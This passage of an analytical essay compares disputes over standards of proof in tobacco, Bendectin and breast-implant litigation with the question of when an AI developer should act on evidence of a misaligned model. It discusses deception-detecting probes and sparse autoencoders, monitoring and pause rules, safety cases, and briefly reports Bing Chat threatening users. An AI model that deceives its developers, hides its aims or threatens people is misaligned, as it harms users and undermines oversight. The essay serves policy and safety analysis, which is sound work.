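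The proposal's defenders had an argument that was independent of industry. Staddon's *Facts vs. Passion* recounts how the National Association of Scholars, a conservative academic group, supported the proposal in a letter of May 2018, pointing to the many findings in social and biomedical science that others had failed to reproduce. Those failures are real, and public data would help to catch them. But the soot studies had already been checked without making their data public. The Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the car industry fund jointly, had given an independent team access to the confidential records and reported in 2000 that the main results held up. A rule meant only to ensure verification could have accepted that check. The proposal instead emphasized public availability, and critics inferred from this that it was written with particular studies in mind. The inference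 is plausible, but it rests on the rule's effects and on who backed it, and the record contains nothing as direct as the tobacco memos.

The EPA issued a softened version in January 2021, two weeks before the change of administration. This version gave less weight to studies whose data were unavailable instead of excluding them. A federal judge in Montana ruled that the agency had been wrong to put the rule into force immediately, and on February 1 he vacated it at the request of the EPA, by then under new leadership. No court ruled on whether the standard was sensible.

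The third measure applies across the federal government, not only to the EPA. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on federal research and scientific information, "Restoring Gold Standard Science". It lists nine qualities that science should have, including being reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, and free of conflicts of interest. Agencies must publish the data and models behind influential scientific findings where they lawfully can. They may not rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" unless the law requires it. One of the order's examples of past practice to correct is hard for its critics to dismiss, because a court had already ruled against the agency involved. The federal fisheries agency had leaned towards worst-case assumptions when it estimated the danger that lobster fishing posed to right whales, and in 2023 an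 appeals court held that the law did not permit this.

The order's enforcement provision drew the most criticism. Each agency head names a senior appointee who handles alleged violations and can order corrections to scientific information. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter objecting that the order borrowed the language of research reform to give political officials control over which findings count. The White House answered that it was restoring public trust after years of unreproducible results and politicised advice. The first effects were procedural. The White House science office issued guidance in June 2025, and in August the agencies published implementation plans, many of which described practices they already had. Critics fear that an official will set aside an inconvenient body of evidence because it is not reproducible enough. This would happen one decision at a time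 and would often look like ordinary scientific caution.

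## The case for strict standards of proof

Demands for proof served the tobacco companies well because such demands are usually reasonable. People who defend strict standards fear the opposite abuse. They argue that a court or regulator willing to act on weak evidence will side with whoever tells the most alarming story. There will always be such stories, because some users of any popular product will fall ill by coincidence. A jury can see the person who fell ill but not the people who will lose a useful product if the alarm is false, most of whom never learn what they lost.

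David Bernstein, a law professor at George Mason University, argues that the experts a jury hears are a biased sample of scientific opinion. Each side in a lawsuit picks experts who agree with it, so a view that one scientist in a hundred holds can get as much of the jury's time as the view of the other ninety-nine, even if every expert is honest. Bernstein therefore wants judges to check experts' methods before the experts testify to a jury. The best example for his side is the litigation over Bendectin, which led to the modern version of that check in federal courts.

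### Bendectin

Bendectin, a pill for morning sickness, went on sale in the United States in 1956. At its peak, as many as a quarter of pregnant American women took it, according to *FDA Approval of Doxylamine–Pyridoxine Therapy for Use in Pregnancy* (2014), by Slaughter, Hearns-Stokes and colleagues at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Another drug for pregnant women, thalidomide, had recently caused thousands of limb defects. In the late 1960s, doctors began writing to medical journals about malformed babies whose mothers had taken Bendectin.

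Many such cases would have occurred even if the drug were harmless. Doctors prescribed it to about 17.5 million pregnant women between 1957 and 1982. Limb defects occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 births whether or not the mother took anything, so as many as 17,500 of these women's children could have had malformed limbs for reasons unrelated to the drug.

Jason Daubert was born in 1973 missing three fingers and a bone in his forearm. According to Undark's *Where Science Enters the Courtroom, the Daubert Name Looms Large*, his mother, who had taken Bendectin three times during the pregnancy, saw a newspaper photograph in 1983 of a girl whose arm looked like his. A jury had just awarded the girl's family $750,000 from Merrell Dow, the drug's manufacturer. Thirteen days after the verdict, Merrell Dow withdrew the drug, which convinced many people that it had something to hide. The company blamed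 bad publicity and the burden of litigation, and the FDA accepted in its *Determination That Bendectin Was Not Withdrawn From Sale for Reasons of Safety* (1999) that safety was not the reason. Insurance was costing the company $10 million a year, while its total income from the drug was only $13 million.

The scientific evidence on Bendectin was unusually good. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1993) records that Steven Lamm, the company's expert, had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients. None had found that Bendectin causes malformations, and the families did not contest this. *Bendectin and birth-defects* (1994), by McKeigue, Lamm and colleagues, combined 27 studies and put the relative risk of any malformation at 0.95, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.04. Lamm's work for Merrell Dow is a reason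 for care, but other evidence pointed the same way. An FDA advisory committee reviewed 13 studies in 1980. Two suggested a weak link with heart defects and cleft palate, but the committee unanimously found no association overall. Birth defects were also as common in the years after the drug was withdrawn as they had been at the height of its use.

A Californian study compared 58 categories of malformation and found that three had a statistical link to Bendectin. For one of them, an abnormally small head, the odds were five times higher. At the usual threshold, about one comparison in twenty shows a link by chance when none exists, so 58 comparisons should produce about three. A lawyer could mislead a jury by mentioning only the small heads, without saying anything false.

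The Dauberts and a second family offered eight experts with impressive credentials. Kozinski (1995), writing for the appeals court in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, sorted their methods into three groups. Some relied on animal experiments, and some on Bendectin's chemical resemblance to other suspect drugs. Others had reanalysed published human studies and found a link that the original researchers had not. One of the experts, Alan Done, had told the jury in the earlier case that each kind of evidence might be insufficient alone but that together they proved the point. Scientists often combine partial evidence, but the human studies, by far the largest body of evidence, went against Done's conclusion.

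In 1993 the Supreme Court required judges to review the reliability of scientific testimony and returned the case to the appeals court. In January 1995 the families lost again. None of their experts claimed to have studied Bendectin and limb defects before being hired as a witness, and after more than a decade of litigation none had published such work in a scientific journal. Only one would say that the drug had injured these children, and he did not explain how he had ruled out other causes. The rest would say only that it was "capable of causing" defects. The court required proof that Bendectin more than doubled the risk, which none of the experts claimed.

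The court also refused to let the families try again. It accepted that the experts might be able to document their methods better, but they could have met the doubling test only by changing their conclusions, which by then would have looked tailored to the case. No jury ever heard the Dauberts' claim, and courts eventually dismissed all the Bendectin suits.

The United States then had no approved drug for morning sickness until 2013, when the same combination returned as Diclegis. The Associated Press' *FDA Approves Return of Drug for Morning Sickness* (2013) called the earlier scare "a false alarm". It is hard to say how much women lost in those thirty years. Slaughter and colleagues report that hospital admissions for nausea in pregnancy rose from 7 per 1,000 births in 1974–1980 to 15 or 16 in 1981–1987. But the second period starts two years before the withdrawal, and the figures come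 from a paper that Lamm co-wrote. Nav Persaud, a Toronto doctor who reanalysed the drug's trials, told Undark that the drug doesn't work, which its present manufacturer denies. The scare may have done more harm than the withdrawal, since Slaughter and colleagues mention anecdotal reports of women who ended pregnancies out of fear.

Strict screening came ten years too late to keep Bendectin on the market. Defenders of strict screening argue that an earlier screen might have prevented the first verdict.

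### Silicone breast implants

The lawsuits over silicone breast implants involved far more money and, at first, much less evidence. Surgeons had used them since the 1960s. Some women with implants developed connective-tissue diseases such as lupus, in which the immune system attacks the body, and blamed leaking silicone. In December 1991 a San Francisco jury awarded one of these women $7.3 million against Dow Corning, the leading manufacturer. In 1994 the manufacturers agreed to a settlement of more than $4 billion. Over 400,000 women registered for it, many more than the fund could pay at the promised rates. Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in May 1995 and did not emerge until 2004.

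The first large study appeared only in June 1994, after the settlement. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic compared 749 women with breast implants with 1,498 similar women without them. Five women with implants and ten without developed a connective-tissue disease, which is the same rate. The manufacturers' sympathisers took this as vindication. In *Assessing the Impact of the Daubert Decision* (Olson and Huber, 1995), Walter Olson complained that companies had agreed to pay $4 billion on claims that medical studies "soon demolished". That was premature, because with so few cases the Mayo study could not exclude a near tripling of the risk.

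Later research mostly supported Olson. A 1996 survey of about 395,000 women working in health care found a higher risk, but the relative risk was only 1.24 and was based on the women's own reports of their illnesses. In 1998, four scientists appointed by a federal judge to advise the courts reported no convincing link between implants and diseases that affect the whole body. The Institute of Medicine, a national advisory body, concluded the same in 1999. The FDA allowed the implants back on general sale in 2006.

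But the women were right about other things. The Institute of Medicine found that ruptures, painful scarring and repeat operations were common. In 2011 the FDA reported a possible link with a rare lymphoma, which later data tied mainly to textured implants. The manufacturers had sold implants for some thirty years without a study large enough to settle the question that later led them to pay billions. A strict standard of proof would have protected them from a false accusation, but it would also have rewarded them for not studying the risks.

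### The campaign against "junk science"

Peter Huber, a fellow of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, popularised the phrase "junk science" in his 1991 book *Galileo's Revenge*. Philip Morris soon adopted the phrase for its own campaign. Huber argued that lawyers and hired experts profit from exaggerating dangers because juries occasionally award enormous sums. Undark quotes D. Michael Risinger, an evidence scholar who thought both sides exaggerated, conceding that proof of causation in such cases had become "extremely lax".

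Huber makes his best argument in his 1995 column on Kozinski's ruling. The Bendectin experts said that the drug "could possibly" cause defects but never said how often, so no study could prove them wrong. However many users a study examined, they could reply that the risk was slightly too small for it to detect. Just as the tobacco companies could always name another missing study, an accuser who makes this type of claim can always name a harm that nobody has yet detected. Likewise, no series of clean tests can refute the claim that a model might be hiding its aims, so a developer can fairly ask its critics what result would change their minds.

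Most of the advocates have backers with an interest in the outcome. Donors fund the Manhattan Institute. On the doubling of risk, Kozinski cited a 1994 paper that Bernstein co-wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation, a business-backed legal group. Silverman's *Fact or Fiction* (2021) argues for stricter screening on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform. He practises at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, which defended cigarette companies for decades.

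Silverman points out that when one judge handles thousands of similar claims together, one decision to admit a doubtful expert lets them all proceed. The company may then settle because fighting the claims would cost more, even if the evidence favours it. This point does not depend on who paid for Silverman's work. The Bendectin litigation is an example.

His newer examples fit less well. He wrote that lawsuits blaming talc and the weedkiller Roundup for cancer contradicted the scientific consensus, citing the Environmental Protection Agency on Roundup. In 2022 a federal appeals court set aside the agency's conclusion that Roundup's active ingredient probably does not cause cancer. In 2024 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed talc as probably carcinogenic, as it had Roundup's active ingredient in 2015. The cancer agency's categories describe the strength of the evidence,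 not the size of the risk, and both disputes continue. But the consensus that looked firm enough in 2021 to justify excluding the plaintiffs' experts looks less firm now.

The campaign had alarming stories of its own. Huber's book highlighted a psychic who won nearly a million dollars after claiming that a brain scan had destroyed her powers. Undark notes that critics consider the case something of a legal fable, and the judge set the award aside.

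### Explanations of AI models that did not hold up

AI research has a similar problem, though it has no hired experts in this sense. Interpretability researchers search enormous numbers of measurements of a model's internals for patterns that make sense to people, and some patterns will make sense by chance.

Sparse autoencoders are the most prominent recent example. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very long list. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for something recognisable, and many seem to. In 2024 Anthropic reported features in one of its models that appeared to represent deception, flattery and the pursuit of power. If such labels were reliable, a developer could monitor the deception feature and raise an alarm when it became active.

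In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a practical test of how well detectors built from these features could identify harmful intent in users' requests, compared with an ordinary probe. A detector that used a single feature could not learn the training examples. One that used about twenty features did well on requests like those in its training data but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The ordinary probe was nearly perfect on both. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap, and the team cut back its basic research on the method.

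A second group, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), tested the same idea more widely in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They used 113 classification datasets and made the task harder in four ways: too few examples, lopsided categories, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Adding autoencoder features to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. They also re-examined tasks where the features had first looked impressive, such as finding faults in a dataset, and got similar results with simple methods.

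A language model acquires its abilities by adjusting millions or billions of internal settings as it processes text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on networks whose settings were random. An automated grader found the resulting features about as easy to interpret as those from trained models, though the trained models' features tended to be more abstract. Researchers had often treated a feature's interpretability as evidence that it revealed something the model had learned, but this experiment showed that a feature can pass that check even when the model has learned nothing.

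All three results concern one family of methods. The first is encouraging for ordinary probes, which are also used to detect deception, but it is unclear how far the result extends to that use. This is because harmful requests are easy to recognise and collect, whereas nobody has many confirmed cases of a model deceiving its developer on its own initiative.

If a developer halts a valuable model because a deception feature became active, and then learns that the feature means nothing, it will have lost months of work. Its staff will be slower to respond next time, and managers who already disliked the method will be able to cite the mistake against it. Hospitals have had a similar problem with patient monitors. Studies have found that 72 to 99 percent of the monitors' alarms are false, and nurses learn to ignore or silence them. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received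 reports of 80 alarm-related deaths between 2009 and mid-2012. A misalignment detector that is often wrong could be worse than none, even if it sometimes catches real misalignment.

### The dispute over SB 1047

This argument entered politics in 2024 with SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans. It also would have let the state's attorney general sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Meta, investors and some prominent academics opposed it. Many opponents called for "evidence-based" policy, implying that the bill lacked evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it was not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

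The opponents of regulation had a case, since nobody had shown that a model had helped an amateur make a biological weapon or carry out a catastrophic cyberattack. Rules written before a danger is understood may regulate the wrong thing, and they are hard to repeal. *Transformer*, a publication on AI policy that favoured regulation, accepted at the time that the evidence was lacking, but replied that waiting for evidence of a catastrophe means waiting for the catastrophe. It proposed if-then commitments, which would require a company only to keep a plan and go on testing until an agreed finding appeared. *Transformer* noted that a group of academics calling for evidence-based policy had proposed a similar blueprint, which matched possible findings to responses. It suggested that anyone who demanded evidence but refused to name such findings might only want to prevent regulation.

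Stephen Casper and his co-authors argued a few months later that governments could require companies to produce evidence, for example by assessing risks and reporting incidents, because companies otherwise have little reason to look for it. In 2025, Newsom signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them.

*Transformer*'s proposal works well when both sides will recognise the finding once it appears, as they often will for a dangerous ability. For misalignment, an if-then commitment takes the argument about evidence out of the legislature and postpones it until the finding appears, when the developer controls most of the information.

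### How high, and what happens in the meantime

Bendectin and the interpretability failures show that some standard of proof is necessary, but they are much weaker evidence of how strict it should be. The Bendectin experts would have failed almost any standard, whether general acceptance, peer review or a doubled risk, so their failure doesn't help in choosing among them. They were also arguing against dozens of human studies, whereas a developer whose newest model has set off an alarm will have no comparable evidence that the model is sound. Bendectin is a strong reason not to let weak evidence override good evidence, but it gives little guidance when weak evidence is all that anyone has.

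Kozinski himself asked in his footnotes how a judge should decide what rate of error is acceptable, and what to make of a method that only the interested party's own experts have tested. He conceded that the doubling rule would deny compensation to some people whom a drug had injured, and that a looser rule would compensate many whom it had not. He thought unfairness was inevitable either way and left the choice to the states.

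The interpretability results are more useful on this point because they rest on fairly ordinary checks. The researchers compared a method with a simpler one, tried it on unfamiliar data, or ran it on a network with nothing to find. A developer could run similar checks on a misalignment detector without waiting years for the science to mature. The results also don't support a developer's case for continuing. A detector that does badly on unfamiliar requests may miss real harm, so a lack of warnings from it is poor evidence that a model is safe.

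In the Bendectin and silicone implant disputes, the burden of proof fell on opposite sides while the evidence was incomplete. Shanna Swan, one of the Dauberts' experts, told Undark that the published studies "do not establish safety". That could not help the families in court, where they had to prove harm. For implants, the FDA put the burden on the manufacturers. It restricted silicone implants in 1992 because the manufacturers had not shown that they were safe, although nobody had shown that they caused disease. Women who needed reconstruction after cancer surgery could still get them through clinical studies, which also collected some of the missing data.

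## The case for setting the bar by the costs of error

On a third view, which comes from statistics and decision theory, the proof a decision needs depends on how much harm an error in each direction would do and on who has to supply the proof. The tobacco record seems to call for acting on less proof and the Bendectin litigation for demanding more, but they conflict only if every decision has to meet the same standard. A warning label on an aspirin bottle does almost no harm if the suspicion turns out to be false, so thin evidence can justify one. Withdrawing the only approved drug for morning sickness on a false suspicion does much more harm.

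### A threshold from two costs

Suppose a developer must decide whether to pause work on a model that may be misaligned. Let p be the probability that it is, given all the evidence so far. If the developer pauses and the model is sound, the pause was needless and costs C, in lost revenue, idle staff and ground lost to competitors. If the developer continues and the model is misaligned, the loss is L. Assume for now that a pause averts the whole of L and that correct decisions cost nothing. Then pausing costs (1 − p)C on average and continuing costs pL. Pausing is the cheaper choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

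p > C ÷ (C + L)

If missing a real misalignment and pausing needlessly are equally bad, the threshold for pausing is a probability of one half, the same as the "more likely than not" standard in US civil courts. If missing a misalignment is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9 percent. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, his maxim reverses the ratio, making a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and puts the threshold for conviction at about 91 percent.

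People often mistake a result that is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level for one that is 95 percent certain. A developer who insisted on being 95 percent sure of misalignment before pausing would be acting as if a needless pause were 19 times as bad as missing a misaligned model, a ratio few executives would defend in public.

The formula is consistent with both earlier cases. Dozens of human studies had made the probability that Bendectin caused birth defects so low that even a large L would not have justified withdrawing it. By 1992, the probability that secondhand smoke caused harm was already high, and the cost of needlessly clearing smoke from an office was modest.

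The formula also allows for pauses that only partly work. If a pause would avert half the loss, perhaps because copies of the model are already in use elsewhere, only that half belongs in the formula, and the threshold rises from 9 to about 17 percent. A developer can also do things other than pause or continue. Suppose a missed misalignment would cost 1,000 units, while needlessly reading through a model's logs would cost 1, a needless two-week pause 20, and needlessly scrapping the model 500. The thresholds for those three responses are 0.1 percent, 2 percent and 33 percent. An unvalidated probe might be enough evidence for the first and far too little for the last. A promise with one trigger and one drastic response ignores this difference, and gives managers who dread the response a reason to dispute the trigger.

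### What the formula leaves unsettled

Nobody knows L, and nobody can estimate p from past cases. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have called estimating the probability of catastrophe from highly capable AI "not meaningful", because no past data exist to calibrate the predictions. They were writing about the technology in general, and a developer with a probe score, an odd test result and an incident log for a particular model has somewhat more to go on, though how much an alarm should change its estimate depends on the detector's error rates.

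Defenders of the rule reply that it requires less knowledge than it seems to. If p is 5 percent, the developer only has to judge whether missing a misaligned model would cost more than 19 times as much as pausing. For a two-week pause, someone might be able to judge that without putting a figure on either cost. A developer that refuses to estimate is still making a choice, because continuing is also a decision. This reply is weaker when p itself is a guess. If one manager puts it at 2 percent and another at 20, and L is ten times C, the first should continue and the second should pause under the formula. The formula still shows that they disagree about p, which the phrase "validated evidence" tends to hide.

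A harder problem arises when L is enormous. If missing a misalignment might cause humanity to lose control of its own future, L could be a million times C, and any hunch above one in a million would justify a pause. Huber's complaint about accusers who can always name an undetected harm applies fully here. One reply is that C can also be very large, because a cautious developer that stops for years may hand the lead to a careless one. Another is that a frightening claim with no evidence behind it should get a lower probability the greater the harm it describes. These replies limit the problem but don't remove it. At one in a million, the answer depends entirely on numbers that nobody can estimate, so the formula is of little use. It is more helpful when p is between one percent and one half and the response is easy to reverse.

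A developer who paused every time p was just above 9 percent would pause needlessly about ten times in eleven. The rule is designed to allow this, but staff and investors will remember the needless pauses. If they stop trusting the developer's warnings, as nurses do with patient monitors that often give false alarms, that loss of trust is another cost of a needless pause.

The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. A company bears nearly all of C itself, while much of L would fall on other people. If L is ten times C but the company would bear only a fifth of it, the company's own threshold is one third instead of one eleventh. Managers could do the sum honestly and still wait for more than three times the probability that would justify a pause in the public interest. Competition makes this worse by raising C. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to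 preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, and later argued for common standards so that a cautious developer would not lose ground to rivals.

### Who produces the evidence

Any estimate of p starts from evidence that somebody chose to collect. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the evidence on AI is biased in ways that lead policymakers to neglect some risks. Companies disclose selectively. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers study what is easy to measure, so they know more about models' openly prejudiced statements than about the subtler associations that remain after developers train those statements away. There is no data on harms that have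 never happened. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it, and engineers neglected the warnings partly because of those successes.

The other biases they find concern the researchers, who come from a narrow set of countries and backgrounds and tend to benefit from new technology. An analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers found that they overwhelmingly emphasized performance over user rights or ethical principles. Industry funds much of the field, and most computer science professors have at some point worked for large technology companies or taken money from them. These industry ties are only circumstantial evidence of bias, since a professor who once held a company grant may still judge that company harshly. Of these biases, selective disclosure matters most for a conditional commitment, because the developer holds nearly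 all the evidence about its own unreleased models.

Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for evidence with past campaigns over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They print three statements with the subject blacked out and invite readers to guess which is about AI. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress on smoking in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate, and the third from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047. The statements are hard to tell apart, which shows that nobody can judge a demand for proof from its wording. It reveals little about motive, since an honest sceptic of a weak claim would use the same words. Casper and colleagues also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped run its campaign and later broke with the company. "A demand for scientific proof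 is always a formula for inaction and delay," he wrote, and he thought such decisions should rest on what is reasonable in the circumstances. "Always" is too strong, as the Bendectin case shows.

Their remedy depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that ignorance is a reason to adopt process rules now, because such rules cost little and produce the missing evidence. In the formula, C is small for process rules, so the threshold is low.

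Casper and colleagues list fifteen goals of this kind. Governments could require developers to register their most advanced systems, assess the risks, bring in independent assessors, report serious incidents and document how they would shut a system down. Governments could also protect whistleblowers and let courts compare one developer's paperwork with another's. When the researchers checked seven jurisdictions in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of the goals and the United States met one, by having an AI safety institute. California and New York have since passed their own laws.

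Casper and colleagues make another argument that bears on promises of the form "if we find X". Companies have a reason not to write dangers down, because a plaintiff's lawyer may later read the file, and the paper quotes legal guidance warning about this. A developer that has promised to pause if it finds misalignment has a similar reason not to look very hard. Duties to test and keep records would weaken that incentive, provided that outsiders can read the records. Critics may call such duties burdensome, or a first step towards heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that the large developers have already promised to do the most demanding of these things, and that if the records lead to stricter rules, it will be because their contents persuaded people.

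### The case for evidence-based policy, restated

Casper and colleagues are most critical of a 2024 article by Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other academics. The article called for "evidence-based" AI policy and included the blueprint of findings and responses that *Transformer* had noted. Casper and colleagues found its milestones too vague for anyone to know when policymakers had reached them. They also pointed out that five of the seventeen had company affiliations that the article did not disclose, including one who was a vice president at Meta.

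Bommasani's group, with three new members, set out its position more fully in July 2025, this time listing company ties. It still wants scientific understanding to guide policy, but accepts that interested parties, such as tobacco and fossil fuel companies, have sometimes used calls for evidence to justify inaction. It notes that what counts as evidence varies by field. Health policy relies heavily on randomised trials, while economic policy also gives weight to theory and forecasts. The group says the evidence for some risks, including loss of control over AI, is partial and perhaps growing. It recommends that policymakers encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers from legal action over good-faith testing of models.

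So by 2025 both groups wanted policy to generate evidence instead of waiting for it. The 2025 article also recommended if-then protocols, because people who disagree about when evidence will appear can still agree on what to do when it does. The groups still differ over which rules governments can adopt before the evidence arrives. The 2024 article said that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policy. The main test used by Bommasani's group is marginal risk, meaning how much danger AI adds to what search engines and other existing technology already make possible. Casper and colleagues answer that forecasts of marginal risk will always be partly speculative, so this test could postpone action indefinitely. They also defend using a model's training cost or computing power to decide which developers must register, since a badly chosen threshold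 would at worst create some unnecessary paperwork. Bommasani's group warns against relying entirely on such proxies.

When it comes to misalignment, Casper and colleagues have the better argument on the central point, because the developer controls access to the model and ordinary scientific curiosity cannot supply the missing evidence. But neither group says how strong the evidence must be once it exists. More testing would give a developer and its critics better evidence to argue over, but they could still argue for years.

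### Four rules against endless deferral

One way legislators have limited this problem is to fix in advance what happens while the evidence is unclear. In 1996 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to add a tenfold margin of safety for infants and children when it sets limits for pesticide residues in food. The agency may use a different margin only if reliable data show that it would be safe, so a manufacturer that wants a looser limit has a strong incentive to produce the data. The default still depends on the agency to enforce it, and environmental groups complain that the EPA sets the extra margin aside too readily. A developer could similarly promise that a model flagged for deception will run without internet access until someone explains the flag.

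Another is a deadline for validation. The same 1996 law gave the EPA two years to develop a programme for testing whether chemicals disrupt hormones, and three years to start using it. The agency did not order companies to begin testing until 2009. In the meantime it gave the lack of an accepted test as its reason for not regulating the weedkiller atrazine on those grounds. The deadline failed because nothing happened when it passed. Congress had done better in 1984, when it told the EPA to set treatment standards for groups of hazardous wastes by certain dates and banned from landfill any listed waste that still had no standard in May 1990. This kind of clause, which lawyers call a hammer, gave waste producers a reason to want the standards finished, and the EPA issued the last group that month.

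OpenAI now combines a deadline with a default on a much shorter timescale. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system whose detectors read a model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams must try to show that the alert is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't do so within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of what it covers. The approach suits alerts about actions, since people can often check within half an hour whether an agent broke into something. Nobody can determine that quickly whether a model has hidden aims, so a deadline for that question would have to be weeks or months long, probably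 with partial restrictions in the meantime.

Even with deadlines and defaults, someone has to decide whether a finding counts, and it helps if that person is not the one who made the promise. US law requires car makers to recall vehicles that have a safety defect. The company usually makes that finding itself, but the federal road safety agency can also make it and order a recall. If the company refuses, a court decides. In 1975, in a case about wheels that broke on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that the government could prove a defect from a significant number of failures in ordinary use, without identifying the engineering fault behind them. A developer who will not act on a record of deceptive behaviour until interpretability researchers can explain its mechanism demands more proof than that court required.

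AI has no such agency. The nearest equivalent is a set of agreements that OpenAI signed on November 16, 2026 with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will spend four months checking, among other things, whether OpenAI's models have tried to undermine their developer during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but complained that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. The published terms cover what the assessors may see and say, which is different from giving them the power to declare that a trigger has been met.

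The most drastic change is to reverse the burden of proof, as drug law does. Under a US statute of 1938, a manufacturer's application to sell a new drug took effect after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had no proof that the drug was dangerous, but she found the company's evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. Each request restarted the clock, and the drug was still unapproved when reports of malformed babies arrived from Europe. Unlike the tobacco companies' calls for more research, Kelsey's requests kept the product off the market. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required makers to show, through "adequate and well-controlled investigations", that a drug works.

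Reversing the burden of proof also harms people. Since the 1970s, critics have complained of a "drug lag", in which American patients went without medicines that doctors abroad were already prescribing. Reversing the burden does not settle how high the bar should be, either. Researchers cannot yet validate a detector that would prove a model misaligned, and they are no closer to being able to prove that a model is aligned. If developers had to prove alignment to the standard that critics of weak evidence demand, none could lawfully train a model. The formula suggests requiring developers only to show that the probability of misalignment is below the threshold, whether that is 9 percent or 1 percent.

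### Safety cases

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, as drug law does. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries, which adopted it long before AI developers took an interest. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring every offshore operator to have its safety case accepted by a regulator before a platform may operate. The operator must identify the platform's hazards and explain how it controls them.

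*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI, holding that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It equates "safe enough" with "does not pose unacceptable risk". Somebody has to decide how much risk is unacceptable before anyone can judge a developer's argument, and that decision depends on the costs of error.

OpenAI has gone furthest towards adopting this in public. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, the company declared that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. The documentation covers three layers of protection:

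- training that avoids rewarding bad behaviour;
- sandboxes, the sealed computer environments that confine the model;
- live monitoring of what the model does.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure in more detail. A member of another team looks for holes in the argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. If a new problem, such as a newly discovered security hole, undermines the argument, a prepared plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect.

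These guidelines contain versions of three of the four rules. Doubt counts against continuing, alerts have a time limit, and the developer has to make the argument. They lack the fourth, an outside decision-maker, because every veto belongs to an OpenAI employee. In a post by thezvi, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz objected that the vetoes all sit at one level of management, and would have given some to the board and to technical staff. He also doubted that following the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, though he thought it far better than what exists.

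OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected new behaviour appears at each new level of ability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment. OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them, and publishing them does not show that it follows them. A November post, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), extended part of the idea by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

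Even a mature industry can produce a worthless safety case. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who had prepared its safety case a few years earlier had assumed that a plane with a long service record was safe anyway, and had missed the hazard that probably destroyed it. An AI developer that believes in its model could easily make the same mistake, and would have less engineering history to correct it. A written dissent is a sensible precaution if the dissenter's position is secure enough to withstand being unpopular.

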